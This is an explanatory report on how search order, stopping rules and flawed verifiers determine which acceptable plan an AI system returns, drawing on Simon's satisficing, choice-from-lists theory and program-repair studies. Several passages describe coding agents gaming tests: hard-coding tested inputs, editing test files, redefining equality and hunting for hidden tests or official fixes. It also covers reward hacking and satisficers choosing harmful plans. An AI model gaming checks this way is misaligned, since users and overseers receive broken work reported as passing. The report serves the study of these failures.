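# How search order and stopping rules determine which acceptable plan an AI returns

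## Why an acceptance test does not settle which plan is returned

Many AI systems solve problems by proposing candidate solutions and checking each one automatically. A coding agent, meaning a language model that edits and runs software on its own, writes a patch and runs the project's tests. A theorem prover tries a proof and passes it to a proof checker. On most tasks many different candidates would pass, and a pass-or-fail check does not rank them. The one the user gets therefore depends on the order in which the system tries candidates and on its rule for stopping. This matters because some candidates pass only because of a flaw in the check.

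Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to write `is_prime`, a function that returns true only for prime numbers, and tells it to make the test suite pass. The suite checks that the function returns true for 7 and 11 and false for 8. One program that passes looks for a divisor between 1 and the input and returns true if it finds none. Another passes by returning true only if the input is 7 or 11, so it is wrong about every other prime. If the agent stops as soon as the suite passes, it returns whichever of these programs it happens to write first, so the same agent with the same tests could deliver either a working function or a broken one.

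*The Verification Horizon* (2026), which sorts the ways coding agents game their tests, uses the term "visible-test overfitting" for code that branches on sample inputs, expected strings or file paths that appear in the tests. One of its examples is a patch to Carbon, a date library for PHP. A visible test changed a particular setting, and the agent added a branch that checks whether that setting differs from the default. The patch may work in general or only for the configuration in the test, and passing the test does not show which.

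Software tests often allow different patches to pass. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised benchmark in which agents repair real software, cites earlier findings that patches can pass because the tests are too weak, and that many accepted patches behave differently from the reference fix. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that such a difference is not necessarily an error, because a human patch may be only one of several acceptable designs. It also treats extra tests as one-sided evidence, since a patch that passes them may still fail on some other valid input.

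In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents produce programs that pass the tests without doing the task. They altered the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. In their simplest example, the instructions still describe an ordinary `is_prime` function, but one test passes only if the function reports that 7 is not prime. They told the agents to put the instructions above the tests, so any pass meant that the agent had cheated. When one expected value was wrong, GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed 76% of the tasks drawn from real software repositories and 2.9% of those drawn from short programming puzzles. Some agents wrote a special case for the tested input. Others edited the test files, redefined equality so that every comparison came out true, or counted function calls so they could answer the same input differently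 the second time. Because no real solution could pass these tests, the rates do not show which program an agent returns when a real solution would also pass.

Newer models differ widely in how often they reward hack, which means gaining score through flaws in the scoring without solving the task. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, tested models for this in 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026, in Ukrainian) reported rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. So the risk from a flawed check depends heavily on which model proposes the candidates.

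### The basic terms

In this report, a plan is any candidate output that has to pass a check before use, including a program, a proof or an answer to a question. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, use the word more narrowly for a course of action, such as the steps an office robot takes to fetch coffee. An acceptance test is the check, which may be a test suite, a second model acting as judge or a minimum score.

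An exploit is a plan that passes a test, or scores well on it, because of a flaw in the test and does not do what the user wanted. This definition leaves out intention, which is hard to establish even when a model writes down its reasoning. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. Thaman takes this as a sign that models often frame exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

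A plan's score is the number the system can compute for it, such as the share of tests it passes or a rating from a reward model, which is a model trained to predict human preference or correctness. A plan's true value is how good it really is. Both versions of `is_prime` have a perfect score, but only one has much true value. Scores can express degrees, while a plain acceptance test only passes or fails a plan. Planning research has long used both. Boutilier and colleagues contrast plans that are sure to reach a stated goal with plans of high expected utility, where utility is a number for how desirable an outcome is. An acceptance test corresponds to the stated goal, and a score corresponds to the utility. Setting a threshold turns a score into an acceptance test, because any plan that scores above the threshold passes.

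A system's proposal distribution gives the probability that it generates each plan, before any checking. For a language model asked to write a program, this is how likely it is to write each possible program in response to that request. The search order is the order in which the system tries plans. The stopping rule determines when the search ends and what the system then returns, which may be nothing.

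### Four rules for picking a plan

A system that can generate plans and check them still needs a procedure for settling on one. Four are common enough, in practice or in theory, to have names:

- First-acceptable search: try candidates one at a time in some order and return the first that passes. If the candidates or the budget run out, return nothing.
- Random acceptable choice: take the plans that pass and draw one at random, with each plan's chance proportional to its probability under the proposal distribution. A uniform version gives every passing plan the same chance.
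- Best-of-n: draw n candidates from the proposal distribution, score them all and return the one with the highest score.
- Quantilizer: fix a fraction q, say one tenth. Rank the plans by score and keep the best ones, down to the point where they make up a share q of the proposal distribution. Then draw one of these at random, again in proportion to its proposal probability.

First-acceptable search and random acceptable choice need only a pass-or-fail verdict. Best-of-n and the quantilizer need a score, and both return a plan even if every candidate is bad, unless the designer adds a threshold. The quantilizer is designed to limit how much more likely any single plan can become than it was under the proposal distribution.

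### Simon's satisficing

The classic account of first-acceptable search comes from Herbert Simon, who looked for a way of choosing that people could actually carry out (*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, 1955). Economists of the time assumed that people know all the alternatives, work out the pay-off of each and take the highest. Simon saw no evidence that people do such computations in choices of any complexity.

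Simon's main simplification was to let the pay-off take only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, with the chooser's aspiration level as the boundary between them. Someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable and anything above it as satisfactory. Both $16,000 and $25,000 would then count as satisfactory, though any sensible seller prefers $25,000. Part of Simon's answer to this objection was that offers often arrive one after another, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), describes the resulting rule, called satisficing, in which the decision maker stops searching as soon as they find an alternative that meets the aspiration level, and chooses it.

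In two chess positions that Simon tried, looking eight moves ahead for each player gave around 10²⁴ legal variations. Searching for a clearly winning line instead of the best line reduced the number to examine to fewer than 100.

But as Simon recognized, the rule identifies a plan only once the search order is set. In the house sale, the surroundings set the order because offers arrive in a definite sequence, so "the first satisfactory offer" has a precise meaning. A chess player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without wondering whether another move also forces mate. Simon admitted that an observer could hardly predict that move, because there is no theory of which options a player will look at first. A companion paper of 1956 focused on the environment rather than the chooser. It described an organism looking for scarce resources, whose path is in effect its search order. *Simon's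 satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose modern implementation, illustrates how much the efficiency of that search depends on the organism's vision and on how directly it moves.

Simon could leave the search order open because "satisfactory" in his 1955 model describes the outcome itself. Once the chooser has found an alternative whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, a satisfactory outcome is certain. In chess, any forced mate wins the game, so it matters little which one the player finds first. An AI system's acceptance test only stands in for what the user wants, so two plans that pass can differ as much as a working function and a list of memorised answers. When both pass, the search order determines whether the system returns the working function or the exploit.

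Simon described a mechanism that narrows the choice. Aspiration levels rise when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and fall when they are scarce, which tends to leave only a few candidates above the threshold. This is less reassuring when the score is flawed, because an exploit with a very high score stays above the threshold each time it rises, while honest plans with ordinary scores fall below it.

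### Function, threshold and sequence

Safety researchers took up satisficing because an AI that stops at "enough" sounds less dangerous than one that pursues a goal without limit. Stuart Armstrong argued that nothing in the definition of a satisficer requires it to make the least effort needed and leave the rest of the world alone, as people imagine it would. In his example, an agent needs an expected utility of at least 0.5, which it can get by pressing a button that produces one paperclip. It could just press the button. It could also build a second agent to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button, or rewrite itself as a maximiser that will press the button along the way. A satisficer is therefore underdefined, because the modest plan and the catastrophic ones all meet its threshold.

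Armstrong (2015), in *Defining a limited satisficer*, concluded that designers would have to specify the modesty they had hoped a satisficer would have automatically. According to the post, a limited satisficer should not effectively help another agent that maximises the same goal, effectively resist one that minimises it, or have large impacts for small gains.

The first comment under the post, apparently by a user named Vaniver, took a different route. A well-specified satisficer in the traditional sense, on this account, has three parts:

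- a function u(x) that measures the desirability of any solution x;
- a threshold u₀;
- a proposal sequence x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, which fixes the solution to consider at each step.

The satisficer goes through the sequence and stops at the first solution with u(x) ≥ u₀. An observer who knows the function u, the threshold u₀ and the sequence can tell exactly which solution it will pick. For `is_prime`, let u be the number of checks passed and u₀ be 3. The satisficer returns the working program if the sequence is "divisor search, comparison", and the exploit if the order is reversed. Armstrong's charge is correct about a satisficer defined only by a function and a threshold, but it does not hold once the definition includes the sequence, although the plan returned may still be a bad one.

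The comment also sketches generalisations in which the threshold depends on the solutions seen so far, the next proposal depends on how earlier ones scored, or the sequence includes randomness. With randomness, the definition fixes a probability for each solution rather than a single answer.

To get modest behaviour, the commenter proposed a "well-behaved" satisficer that considers options in ascending order of a second measure, n(x), for effort and harmful side effects, and stops at the first adequate one. For an agent that has to keep a room at the right level of light, adjusting the curtains comes very early in the order, so the agent does that. Launching a satellite to block the sun comes much later, and a mission to destroy the sun comes so late that the search will almost certainly never reach it. If the order is strict, the agent in effect minimises n(x) among the solutions that meet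 the threshold. Computing that minimum would lose the computational savings that make satisficing attractive, so the commenter settled for a sequence in which effort generally increases, with exceptions. This makes the protection approximate, because an exception could put a harmful plan ahead of the harmless ones.

A later comment objected that the scheme tacitly assumes that disturbing the outside world takes effort. Suppose that "make 10 paperclips" and "make 10 paperclips and kill all humans" differ only slightly in what they require of the agent. Both meet the threshold, and the satisficer may choose whichever it finds first. Armstrong agreed, and gave this problem as the reason for penalising such additions directly. n(x) already includes side effects as well as effort, so a correct n would put the lethal plan late in the order however easy it was. But n then depends on a measure of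 side effects, which is a second test that can have its own flaws. The problem hardly arises in the lighting example, because the harmless option is also by far the easiest.

In programming, the easiest plan that passes the tests is often not an honest solution. Comparing an input with 7 and 11 takes less work than finding divisors, and it has no side effects until someone relies on the answer. A search that runs from low effort to high would try this exploit first. The difference in effort should grow as the honest solution gets harder, and one recent result is consistent with that. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models unseen programming problems in an environment designed to keep the answer from leaking. Nearly every model still tried to recover the answer by searching the project's history for the official fix or scanning the file system for hidden tests, and these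 attempts clustered on the hardest problems.

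## Independent sampling until a plan passes

The simplest form of first-acceptable search repeatedly sends a language model the same request, with no memory of earlier attempts, until an answer passes. Each attempt is an independent draw from the proposal distribution, so the search order has no effect on which plan the user is likely to get. Every plan has exactly the same chance of being returned as it would under random acceptable choice.

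In the `is_prime` example, suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of producing the divisor search, a 5% chance of producing the comparison with 7 and 11, and a 75% chance of producing something that fails the tests. A quarter of attempts pass, and four fifths of those are the divisor search. An agent that keeps trying until something passes therefore returns the working function with probability 80% and the exploit with probability 20%. These odds are the same whether the first pass comes on attempt one or attempt fifty.

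### Why the order drops out

Let μ(x) be the probability that one draw produces plan x, and let s be the probability that one draw passes the test. Suppose x passes, and the search stops after N draws if none of them pass.

1. The search returns x at draw k if the first k − 1 draws fail and draw k is x. Because the draws are independent, this has probability (1 − s)^(k−1) × μ(x).
2. Adding these up from k = 1 to k = N gives the probability that the search returns x at all, which is μ(x) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)/s.
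3. The search returns something unless all N draws fail, so it returns something with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N.
4. Dividing the result of step 2 by that of step 3 leaves μ(x)/s. This is the chance that the returned plan is x, given that the search returns a plan.

Random acceptable choice also picks x with probability μ(x)/s, by definition. This probability does not depend on k or N. Sampling until a plan passes is a form of rejection sampling, which statisticians use to draw from a distribution they cannot sample directly. If the test is random, as a language model judge can be, μ(x) becomes μ(x) times the probability that the test passes x, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

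Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the same equivalence from the other direction, starting with a system that draws all N candidates at once, tests them all and picks at random among those that pass. The proof gives every candidate a random arrival time between 0 and 1. Because arrival times don't depend on what the candidates contain, taking the earliest one that passes is the same as picking at random among all that pass. A system can therefore stop at the first pass with no loss. In Iyengar's simulations of programming-contest tasks, based on rates measured for each task, stopping early used 5 to 25% less of the budget and came within a quarter of a percentage point of the full batch's success rate.

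The equivalence holds only if the order in which plans are tested is unrelated to their properties. It doesn't apply to a system that draws a batch and tests the shortest program first, or to an agent that rewrites its last failed attempt.

### The success formula and its ceiling

Iyengar's formula for a single task uses three numbers:

- p, the chance that a draw is correct;
- t, the true acceptance rate, meaning the share of correct plans that the test passes;
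- f, the false acceptance rate, meaning the share of wrong plans that the test passes.

A draw is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp. It is wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). Together these make up the chance of a pass, s = a + f(1 − p). The probability that the search returns a correct plan within N draws is then

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor, a/s, is the precision of acceptance, which is the share of passed plans that are correct. The second is the chance that at least one plan passes, from step 3 above. More draws push the second factor towards 1 but don't change the first, so the chance of success can't exceed a/s.

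With p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a is 0.27, s is 0.305 and the ceiling is about 88.5%. With the same test on a harder task where p = 0.01, a falls to 0.009, s to 0.0585 and the ceiling to about 15%.

| Chance that a draw is correct | Draws allowed | Returns a correct plan | Returns an exploit | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 27% | 3.5% | 69.5% |
| 30% | 10 | 86.2% | 11.2% | 2.6% |
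| 30% | 1,000 | 88.5% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| 1% | 1 | 0.9% | 4.95% | 94.15% |
| 1% | 10 | 7.0% | 38.3% | 54.7% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 15.4% | 84.6% | 0.0% |

On the hard task, searches that would have returned no plan mostly return exploits when they run longer. The ratio of correct plans to exploits is the same after one draw as after a thousand.

The ceiling can also be written as the odds that a passing plan is correct, which are p/(1 − p) × t/f. The test multiplies the model's own odds by t/f, which is 18 in both examples. That turns odds of 3 to 7 into about 8 to 1, but 1 to 99 into only 1 to 5.5. To raise the harder task's ceiling to 88%, the designer would have to cut the false acceptance rate from 5% to about 0.12%.

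False acceptances do far more harm than false rejections, because a wrongly rejected plan usually leads only to another attempt, while a wrongly accepted one ends the search. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers, and its figures allow a rough comparison. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, a rule-based answer checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. For a model that is right 30% of the time, the formula gives these checkers ceilings of 100% and 52%. A reward model rejected 39.2% of correct answers but passed only 2.0% of wrong ones, which gives a ceiling of 93% but requires about five attempts on average, compared with two for the language model checker. However, the wrong answers in the reward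 model's test were artificially corrupted, which may make them easier to catch than a model's own mistakes.

If the system draws only one plan, a test cannot raise the chance of returning a correct one, because tp is never more than p. Iyengar found this with a coding agent on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, where filtering a single attempt through a language-model judge lowered the share of issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%. That comparison counts an empty answer as a failure, so a user who would rather have no patch than a broken one might still prefer the filter.

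Errors compound when an agent works in steps. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derive the same precision for an agent that retries each step until a check accepts it, then extend the result to a chain of steps. If each accepted step is correct with probability 88.5%, all 20 steps of a chain are correct only about 9% of the time. Their theorem assumes the same error rates at every step, but when they tested GPT-6 Astra on chains of arithmetic, its rate of wrong samples varied sharply between states, so a single pooled rate did not fit the data.

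The formula also has to be calculated separately for each task and then averaged, because tasks differ in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older open model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of problems. Iyengar's figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. This variation in difficulty also makes late acceptances less trustworthy than early ones.

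Even when some attempts are correct, the system still has to pick one out. In *Large Language Monkeys*, whose samples Iyengar reuses, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) raised the number of attempts per MATH problem from 100 to 10,000. The share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but when the system had to choose a single answer, by majority vote or with a reward model, the largest gain in accuracy was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

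### How much likelier a rare plan can become

Amplification is the probability that a rule returns a plan divided by the probability that the proposal distribution generates it. By step 2 of the proof, a plan that always passes the test is amplified by (1 − (1 − s)^N)/s. This is never more than 1/s, however long the search runs, and a plan that the test sometimes rejects is amplified less. In the examples above, the limit is 3.3 on the easier task and 17 on the harder one. If the agent has a one-in-a-million chance on each attempt of writing an especially harmful program that passes, the search on the harder task returns that program at most about 17 times in a million.

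The bound, 1/s, is also the average number of draws an unlimited search needs to find a plan that passes. A search that needs three or four draws on average can therefore make no plan more than three or four times likelier than it is in a single draw.

The bound limits the chance of returning any one rare exploit better than it limits the chance of returning some exploit. On the harder task, wrong plans that pass make up about 5% of proposals but 85% of what an unlimited search returns, even though no single plan's probability rises by more than a factor of 17. The bound is also weakest where a designer would most want it. On the altered tasks in ImpossibleBench, no honest program can pass, so a is zero and every plan the search returns is an exploit. If the agent cheats on one attempt in a thousand, s is 0.001, the bound is 1,000, and an unlimited search is certain to return an exploit.

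The 1/s limit applies only to selection. It does not bound the effect of training a model against a flawed test, which changes the proposal distribution itself. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against a judge that tended to approve generic openings. Eventually 94.26% of the model's outputs were the words "Thought Process:".

### Two meanings of "a random acceptable plan"

The equivalence holds for a random choice weighted by the proposal distribution. Choosing uniformly among the distinct plans that pass can give very different results.

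`is_prime` shows how much the weighted rule can differ from a uniform choice. If the function takes only whole numbers from 1 to 100, and programs that give the same answers count as the same plan, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible plans. The three checks in the test suite fix the answers for 7, 8 and 11, so 2⁹⁷ plans pass, or about 1.6 × 10²⁹. Only one of them is right about every number. A uniform choice would practically never find it, while the agent in the earlier example returns it 80% of the time. The weighted rule does well only because the model tends to write sensible programs. If the model were more likely to write the exploit, the weighted rule would return mostly exploits.

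Choosing uniformly among the passing plans also sets no useful limit on how much the choice can raise a plan's probability above the model's probability of writing it. If M plans pass, each has a 1/M chance of being returned, even one that the model would write once in a trillion attempts.

Iyengar describes the selector as a uniform choice among accepted candidates. The choice is uniform over draws rather than distinct programs, so a program that the model writes 40 times in a batch has 40 chances of being chosen, and the result follows the proposal distribution rather than the unweighted rule. Removing duplicates before choosing would change this. Suppose 100 draws pass, of which 80 are the same working program and 20 are different exploits. A random choice among the draws is correct 80% of the time. Removing the duplicates leaves 21 programs, and a random choice among them is correct less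 than 5% of the time.

### What happens as models improve

People use "false positive rate" for both the false acceptance rate f, which is the share of wrong plans that pass, and the share of passed plans that are wrong, which is one minus the precision. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for the second that is equivalent to f(1 − p)/s in the notation above. Because the second rate also depends on p, the two can move in opposite directions, and they do on coding tests.

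Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. They accepted programs that passed the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, then used a much larger test suite to decide which were correct. The weaker the model, the more of its passing programs were wrong. For many weak models, the share of passing programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so even unlimited resampling could not have matched that accuracy.

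Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass the same original tests and found that it rises with model ability. Across 17 models, it ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve.

Both results can hold, as an example with invented success rates shows. Suppose the weak model is right on 10% of attempts, the strong one is right on 90%, and the tests pass every correct program. In 1,000 attempts, the weak model writes 900 wrong programs, of which 1.5%, or about 14, pass alongside 100 correct ones, so 12% of its passing programs are wrong. The strong model writes 100 wrong programs, of which 31 pass alongside 900 correct ones, so 3% of its passing programs are wrong.

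A likely reason for the rise in f is that better models make subtler mistakes. Stroebl and colleagues give an example of a near miss, although from an older model. The task was to return the positive numbers in a list. The model's program also converted them to integers, and it passed because the original tests contained only integers.

Precision matters most to a user who has just received a plan. But it depends on how hard the tasks were, so precision measured on easier tasks can make plans for harder ones seem more reliable than they are. If 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs still passed on a task that it solves only 1% of the time, just 3% of its passing programs would be correct. With Vicuna's rate of 1.5% and the same chance of success, 40% would be correct. Gupta and Joshi report a similar decline for a checker that works without a reference answer. It rejected 68% of wrong answers from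 a weak model but only 17% from a strong one.

When tests give scores, the problem is partly due to calibration. Iyengar compared wrong MATH-500 answers from a large and a small Llama model. For 16 of 19 reward models, the large model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this was true for only 9 of the 19. A designer with some labelled answers can reset the threshold this way whenever the proposing model changes, but an ordinary pass-or-fail test suite has no threshold to adjust.

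### Checking the same plan again

Repeating a check could lower the false acceptance rate. Zhao and colleagues calculate the effect if the checks erred independently and a plan had to pass all k of them. Each check would multiply the odds by t/f. On the harder task above, a second check would raise the ceiling from 15% to 77% and the average number of attempts from 17 to 95. A third would raise the ceiling to 98% and the average to 135 attempts.

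Real checks rarely err independently. Rerunning a fixed test suite normally gives the same verdict, so it adds nothing. Checks by language models vary more, but a wrong answer that passes one check tends to pass the next. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models this by giving each wrong answer its own probability of passing. Each check removes mostly the errors that are easy to catch, which leaves harder ones for later checks. In Han's example, half of the answers are correct, a single check passes 30% of wrong answers on average, and the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.3. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of the answers that passed five checks would be correct, as would 99.9994% of those that passed ten. With the correlation, the figures are 95.3% and 98.2%.

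If some wrong answers always pass, repeating the check can raise precision only so far. Suppose a checker always passes correct plans and has a blind spot covering 1% of wrong ones. On a task with p = 0.01, no number of repeats can raise precision above about 50%. Blind spots may be much larger when a model checks its own work. Han cites Tsui's finding that 14 open models missed, on average, 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, but caught the same errors when they came from outside.

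Repeated checks can even lower precision. In Han's model, this happens when correct answers that nearly always pass are rarer than wrong answers that nearly always pass, because a long series of checks then removes correct answers faster than wrong ones. According to Iyengar, a majority vote among judge calls lowers the ceiling if it raises the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. In one of Iyengar's examples, 40% of answers are correct. Judges always accept 90% of the correct answers and always reject the rest, so voting doesn't change how many correct answers pass. Of the wrong answers, 60% have a 75% chance of passing a single call, and the others have a 5% chance. With enough votes, the first group always passes and the second never does. The false acceptance rate rises from 47% to 60%, and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. The ceiling can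 also rise despite more false acceptances. If each call instead accepted every correct answer with probability 60%, voting would raise their acceptance to 100% and the ceiling from 46% to 53%.

Iyengar then checked the condition on verdicts from eight language-model judges, comparing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority of nine such calls. On MATH-500, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 50.7% to 53.4%, a proportionally larger rise than for correct answers, which went from 93.1% to 95.5%. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The extra calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of tasks, but the average ceiling hardly moved and success changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points, so the calls were mainly a waste of money. The extra calls helped on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where acceptance of wrong answers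 fell by a quarter, the ceiling rose on 86% of tasks, and success rose by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates per question.

Using different judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human labels. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

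Han recommends making the checks less alike instead of adding more, for example by using another model family, an outside source or a tool. Kohli's panel already covered seven families, so switching to another language model may not be enough. Running the program on new inputs is more promising, as long as the expected outputs come from a reliable source, because it does not depend on a model's judgement of the code.

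## Searching candidates in a fixed order

Some systems test candidates in ranked order instead of sampling at random. For example, a repair tool may try small edits before large ones, or a system may generate a hundred plans and test the most likely first. The search returns the highest-ranked plan that passes, and it returns the same plan every time it runs. The limit on amplification under independent sampling no longer applies, because an exploit that a model would write once in a million attempts is certain to reach the user if it ranks ahead of every other plan that passes.

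When many wrong plans pass, a ranking has to be very good to help. Suppose a list holds one correct plan and w wrong plans that also pass, and each wrong plan independently has probability r of ranking ahead of the correct one. The search returns the correct plan with probability (1 − r)^w. For an even chance of success, r must be about 3.4% with 20 wrong plans and about 0.14%, or one in 700, with 500. Real exploits often resemble each other, so a ranking that places one below the correct plan may place many others below it too.

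### Choice from lists

Economists usually assume that people choose from a set, so the order of the options makes no difference. *A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) studies what happens when people meet the options one after another. In the model, a list is a finite sequence of distinct options, and a choice function D picks one option from every list. Simon's satisficer is a choice function that takes the first option that reaches a threshold, or the last option on the list if none does. First-acceptable search differs only in returning nothing when every option fails.

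Their main condition, partition independence, concerns what happens when someone cuts a list into two parts, L₁ and L₂, chooses from each part, and then chooses between the two winners in their original order. The result has to match the choice from the whole list:

D(L₁ followed by L₂) = D(D(L₁), D(L₂)).

Rubinstein and Salant prove that this is equivalent to another condition: deleting an option that the function did not choose never changes the choice. They also show that every function satisfying these conditions ranks the options, allowing ties, and picks from the highest-ranked group on the list. Within a tied group, it either always takes the first member or always takes the last. The proof compares options in pairs. If a beats b in both orders, a ranks higher. If the first one listed wins in both orders, or the last one does, they are tied. A satisficer has only two groups. It takes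 the first satisfactory option or, if there are none, the last unsatisfactory one.

An acceptance test also sorts plans into two groups, so the theorem applies to AI search. A system can split a long list among several machines and get the same answer as one machine would, provided it returns the passing plan from the earliest part of the list rather than the one found soonest. The deletion condition also implies that adding candidates either leaves the result unchanged or replaces it with one of the added candidates. So if an exploit comes before a correct plan in the list, adding more candidates cannot make the search return that correct plan. Time limits break the deletion condition because failing candidates use up time, so removing them can let a search that returned nothing find a plan.

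If the order is a random shuffle of the distinct plans, each plan that passes is equally likely to be returned. Rubinstein and Salant also show that, however likely each order is, removing one plan never lowers another plan's chance of being returned. Blocking a known exploit can therefore raise the correct plan's chance, but it can also raise the chance of the next exploit on the list.

### How people search a list

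People often let an arbitrary order decide what they look at. Rubinstein and Salant asked 131 students to imagine editing a law journal with time to read only three of seven acceptable papers, which were numbered arbitrarily. About 39% chose papers 1, 2 and 3. Overall, 79% of the students chose paper 1 and 14% chose paper 5.

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, tested Simon's theory more directly. They offered students lists of 10, 20 or 40 options. Each option was an addition and subtraction problem written out in words and worth its answer in dollars, so finding its value took effort. In the basic experiment, 22 students made 657 choices without a time limit. They failed to choose the best option 38% of the time and gave up 17% of the available money on average. The failure rate ranged from 7% for lists of 10 short problems to 65% for lists of 40 long ones.

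A further experiment tracked how 76 students searched. The computer paid out whichever option the student had selected at a random moment within two minutes, so students had a reason to always keep their best find so far selected. Most of them moved from lower to higher values, as they would if they worked out one sum at a time, and tended to stop once they had found a value above some threshold. With short sums, the estimated threshold was $9.54 for ten options and $15.54 for forty. With long sums, it fell to $6.36 and $10.84. These thresholds correctly described about 86% of decisions to stop or continue for short sums and 78% for long ones, compared with 50% for arbitrary stopping. In the researchers' model of an ideal searcher, the threshold does not depend on the number of options, so the students seem to have followed a rule of thumb.

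About half of the students searched from the top of the screen to the bottom, and they found the best option less often when it was lower down. In another experiment, the researchers told students that a sum's value was unrelated to its position or length, but the students still tended to search from top to bottom and from short sums to long ones.

Apart from arithmetic errors, these students could see the true value of any option they examined, so a poor search order could only make them miss a better option.

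### Repairs that delete the faulty code

Automated program repair has the longest record of what happens when a search stops at the first candidate that passes a weak test. A repair system starts with a buggy program that fails some of the tests in a test suite. It edits the program and reruns the tests until a version passes them all. Researchers call any passing patch "plausible" and reserve "correct" for one that fixes the bug.

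*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches from three program repair systems and found that few were correct. GenProg, which evolves edits by a genetic search, had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs, but it had correct patches for only 2. AE, a related system, had reportedly fixed 54 of the same 105 bugs and had correct patches for 3. RSRepair, which searches at random, had reportedly fixed all 24 bugs it tried and had correct patches for 2. For 37 of GenProg's 55 bugs, none of the reported patches produced the right output even on the tests used to check them. Some of the test scripts had checked only that the program exited without an error code.

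Of the 181 patches that passed properly, 163 amounted to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or making a function return early. For GenProg alone, 104 out of 110 did. Some of the patches removed useful features or opened new security holes. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, explain that deletions pass so easily because the bug typically sits in code that the failing test runs but few other tests do. Removing that code makes the failing test pass and breaks nothing that the suite checks.

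Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found test-passing patches for 27 bugs, as many as AE and more than GenProg's 18, and its patches were correct for 3 of the 27.

GenProg's search did little to put better patches first. It scored each edited program by the number of tests passed, but for most bugs the original program already passed every test except one. The score could therefore improve only when a program passed that last test, so it couldn't guide the search before then. When Qi and colleagues added tests that exposed the wrong patches and reran GenProg on those bugs, it produced no patches, because its search space contained very few correct ones.

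### Hand-written and learned orders

*Staged Program Repair with Condition Synthesis* (Long and Rinard, 2015) presents SPR, a system that searches a richer space of edits in a deliberate order. SPR first ranks the program's statements by how suspicious they are. A statement is more suspicious if failing tests run it more often, passing tests run it less often, and it runs late in the failing tests. SPR then tries edits that only change the condition of an existing "if" statement, then edits that insert new conditions, and later edits that replace or copy statements.

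One of SPR's successes was a fix to the interpreter for the programming language PHP. Creating a certain date object from an empty value crashed the interpreter, because an "if" statement treated the call as a different kind. SPR had one failing test and 6,974 passing ones to work from. It loosened the statement's condition to include the empty value, which had the same effect as the developers' own fix.

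Prophet, a successor, searches the same space in a learned order. It is trained on patches that human developers wrote, and it uses features of each edit and of how the edit fits the surrounding code to estimate how likely the candidate is to be correct.

Long and Rinard compared the orders on 69 real bugs, after excluding from the original 105 the 36 that turned out to be deliberate changes to the software. They built 16 versions of the search space for each bug, or 1,104 spaces in all. For the 24 bugs with a correct patch in at least one space, they ran SPR and Prophet on all 16 versions with a 12-hour limit, for a total of 768 runs. There was usually at most one correct patch per bug. Outside php, passing patches were typically hundreds to a thousand times as common as correct ones.

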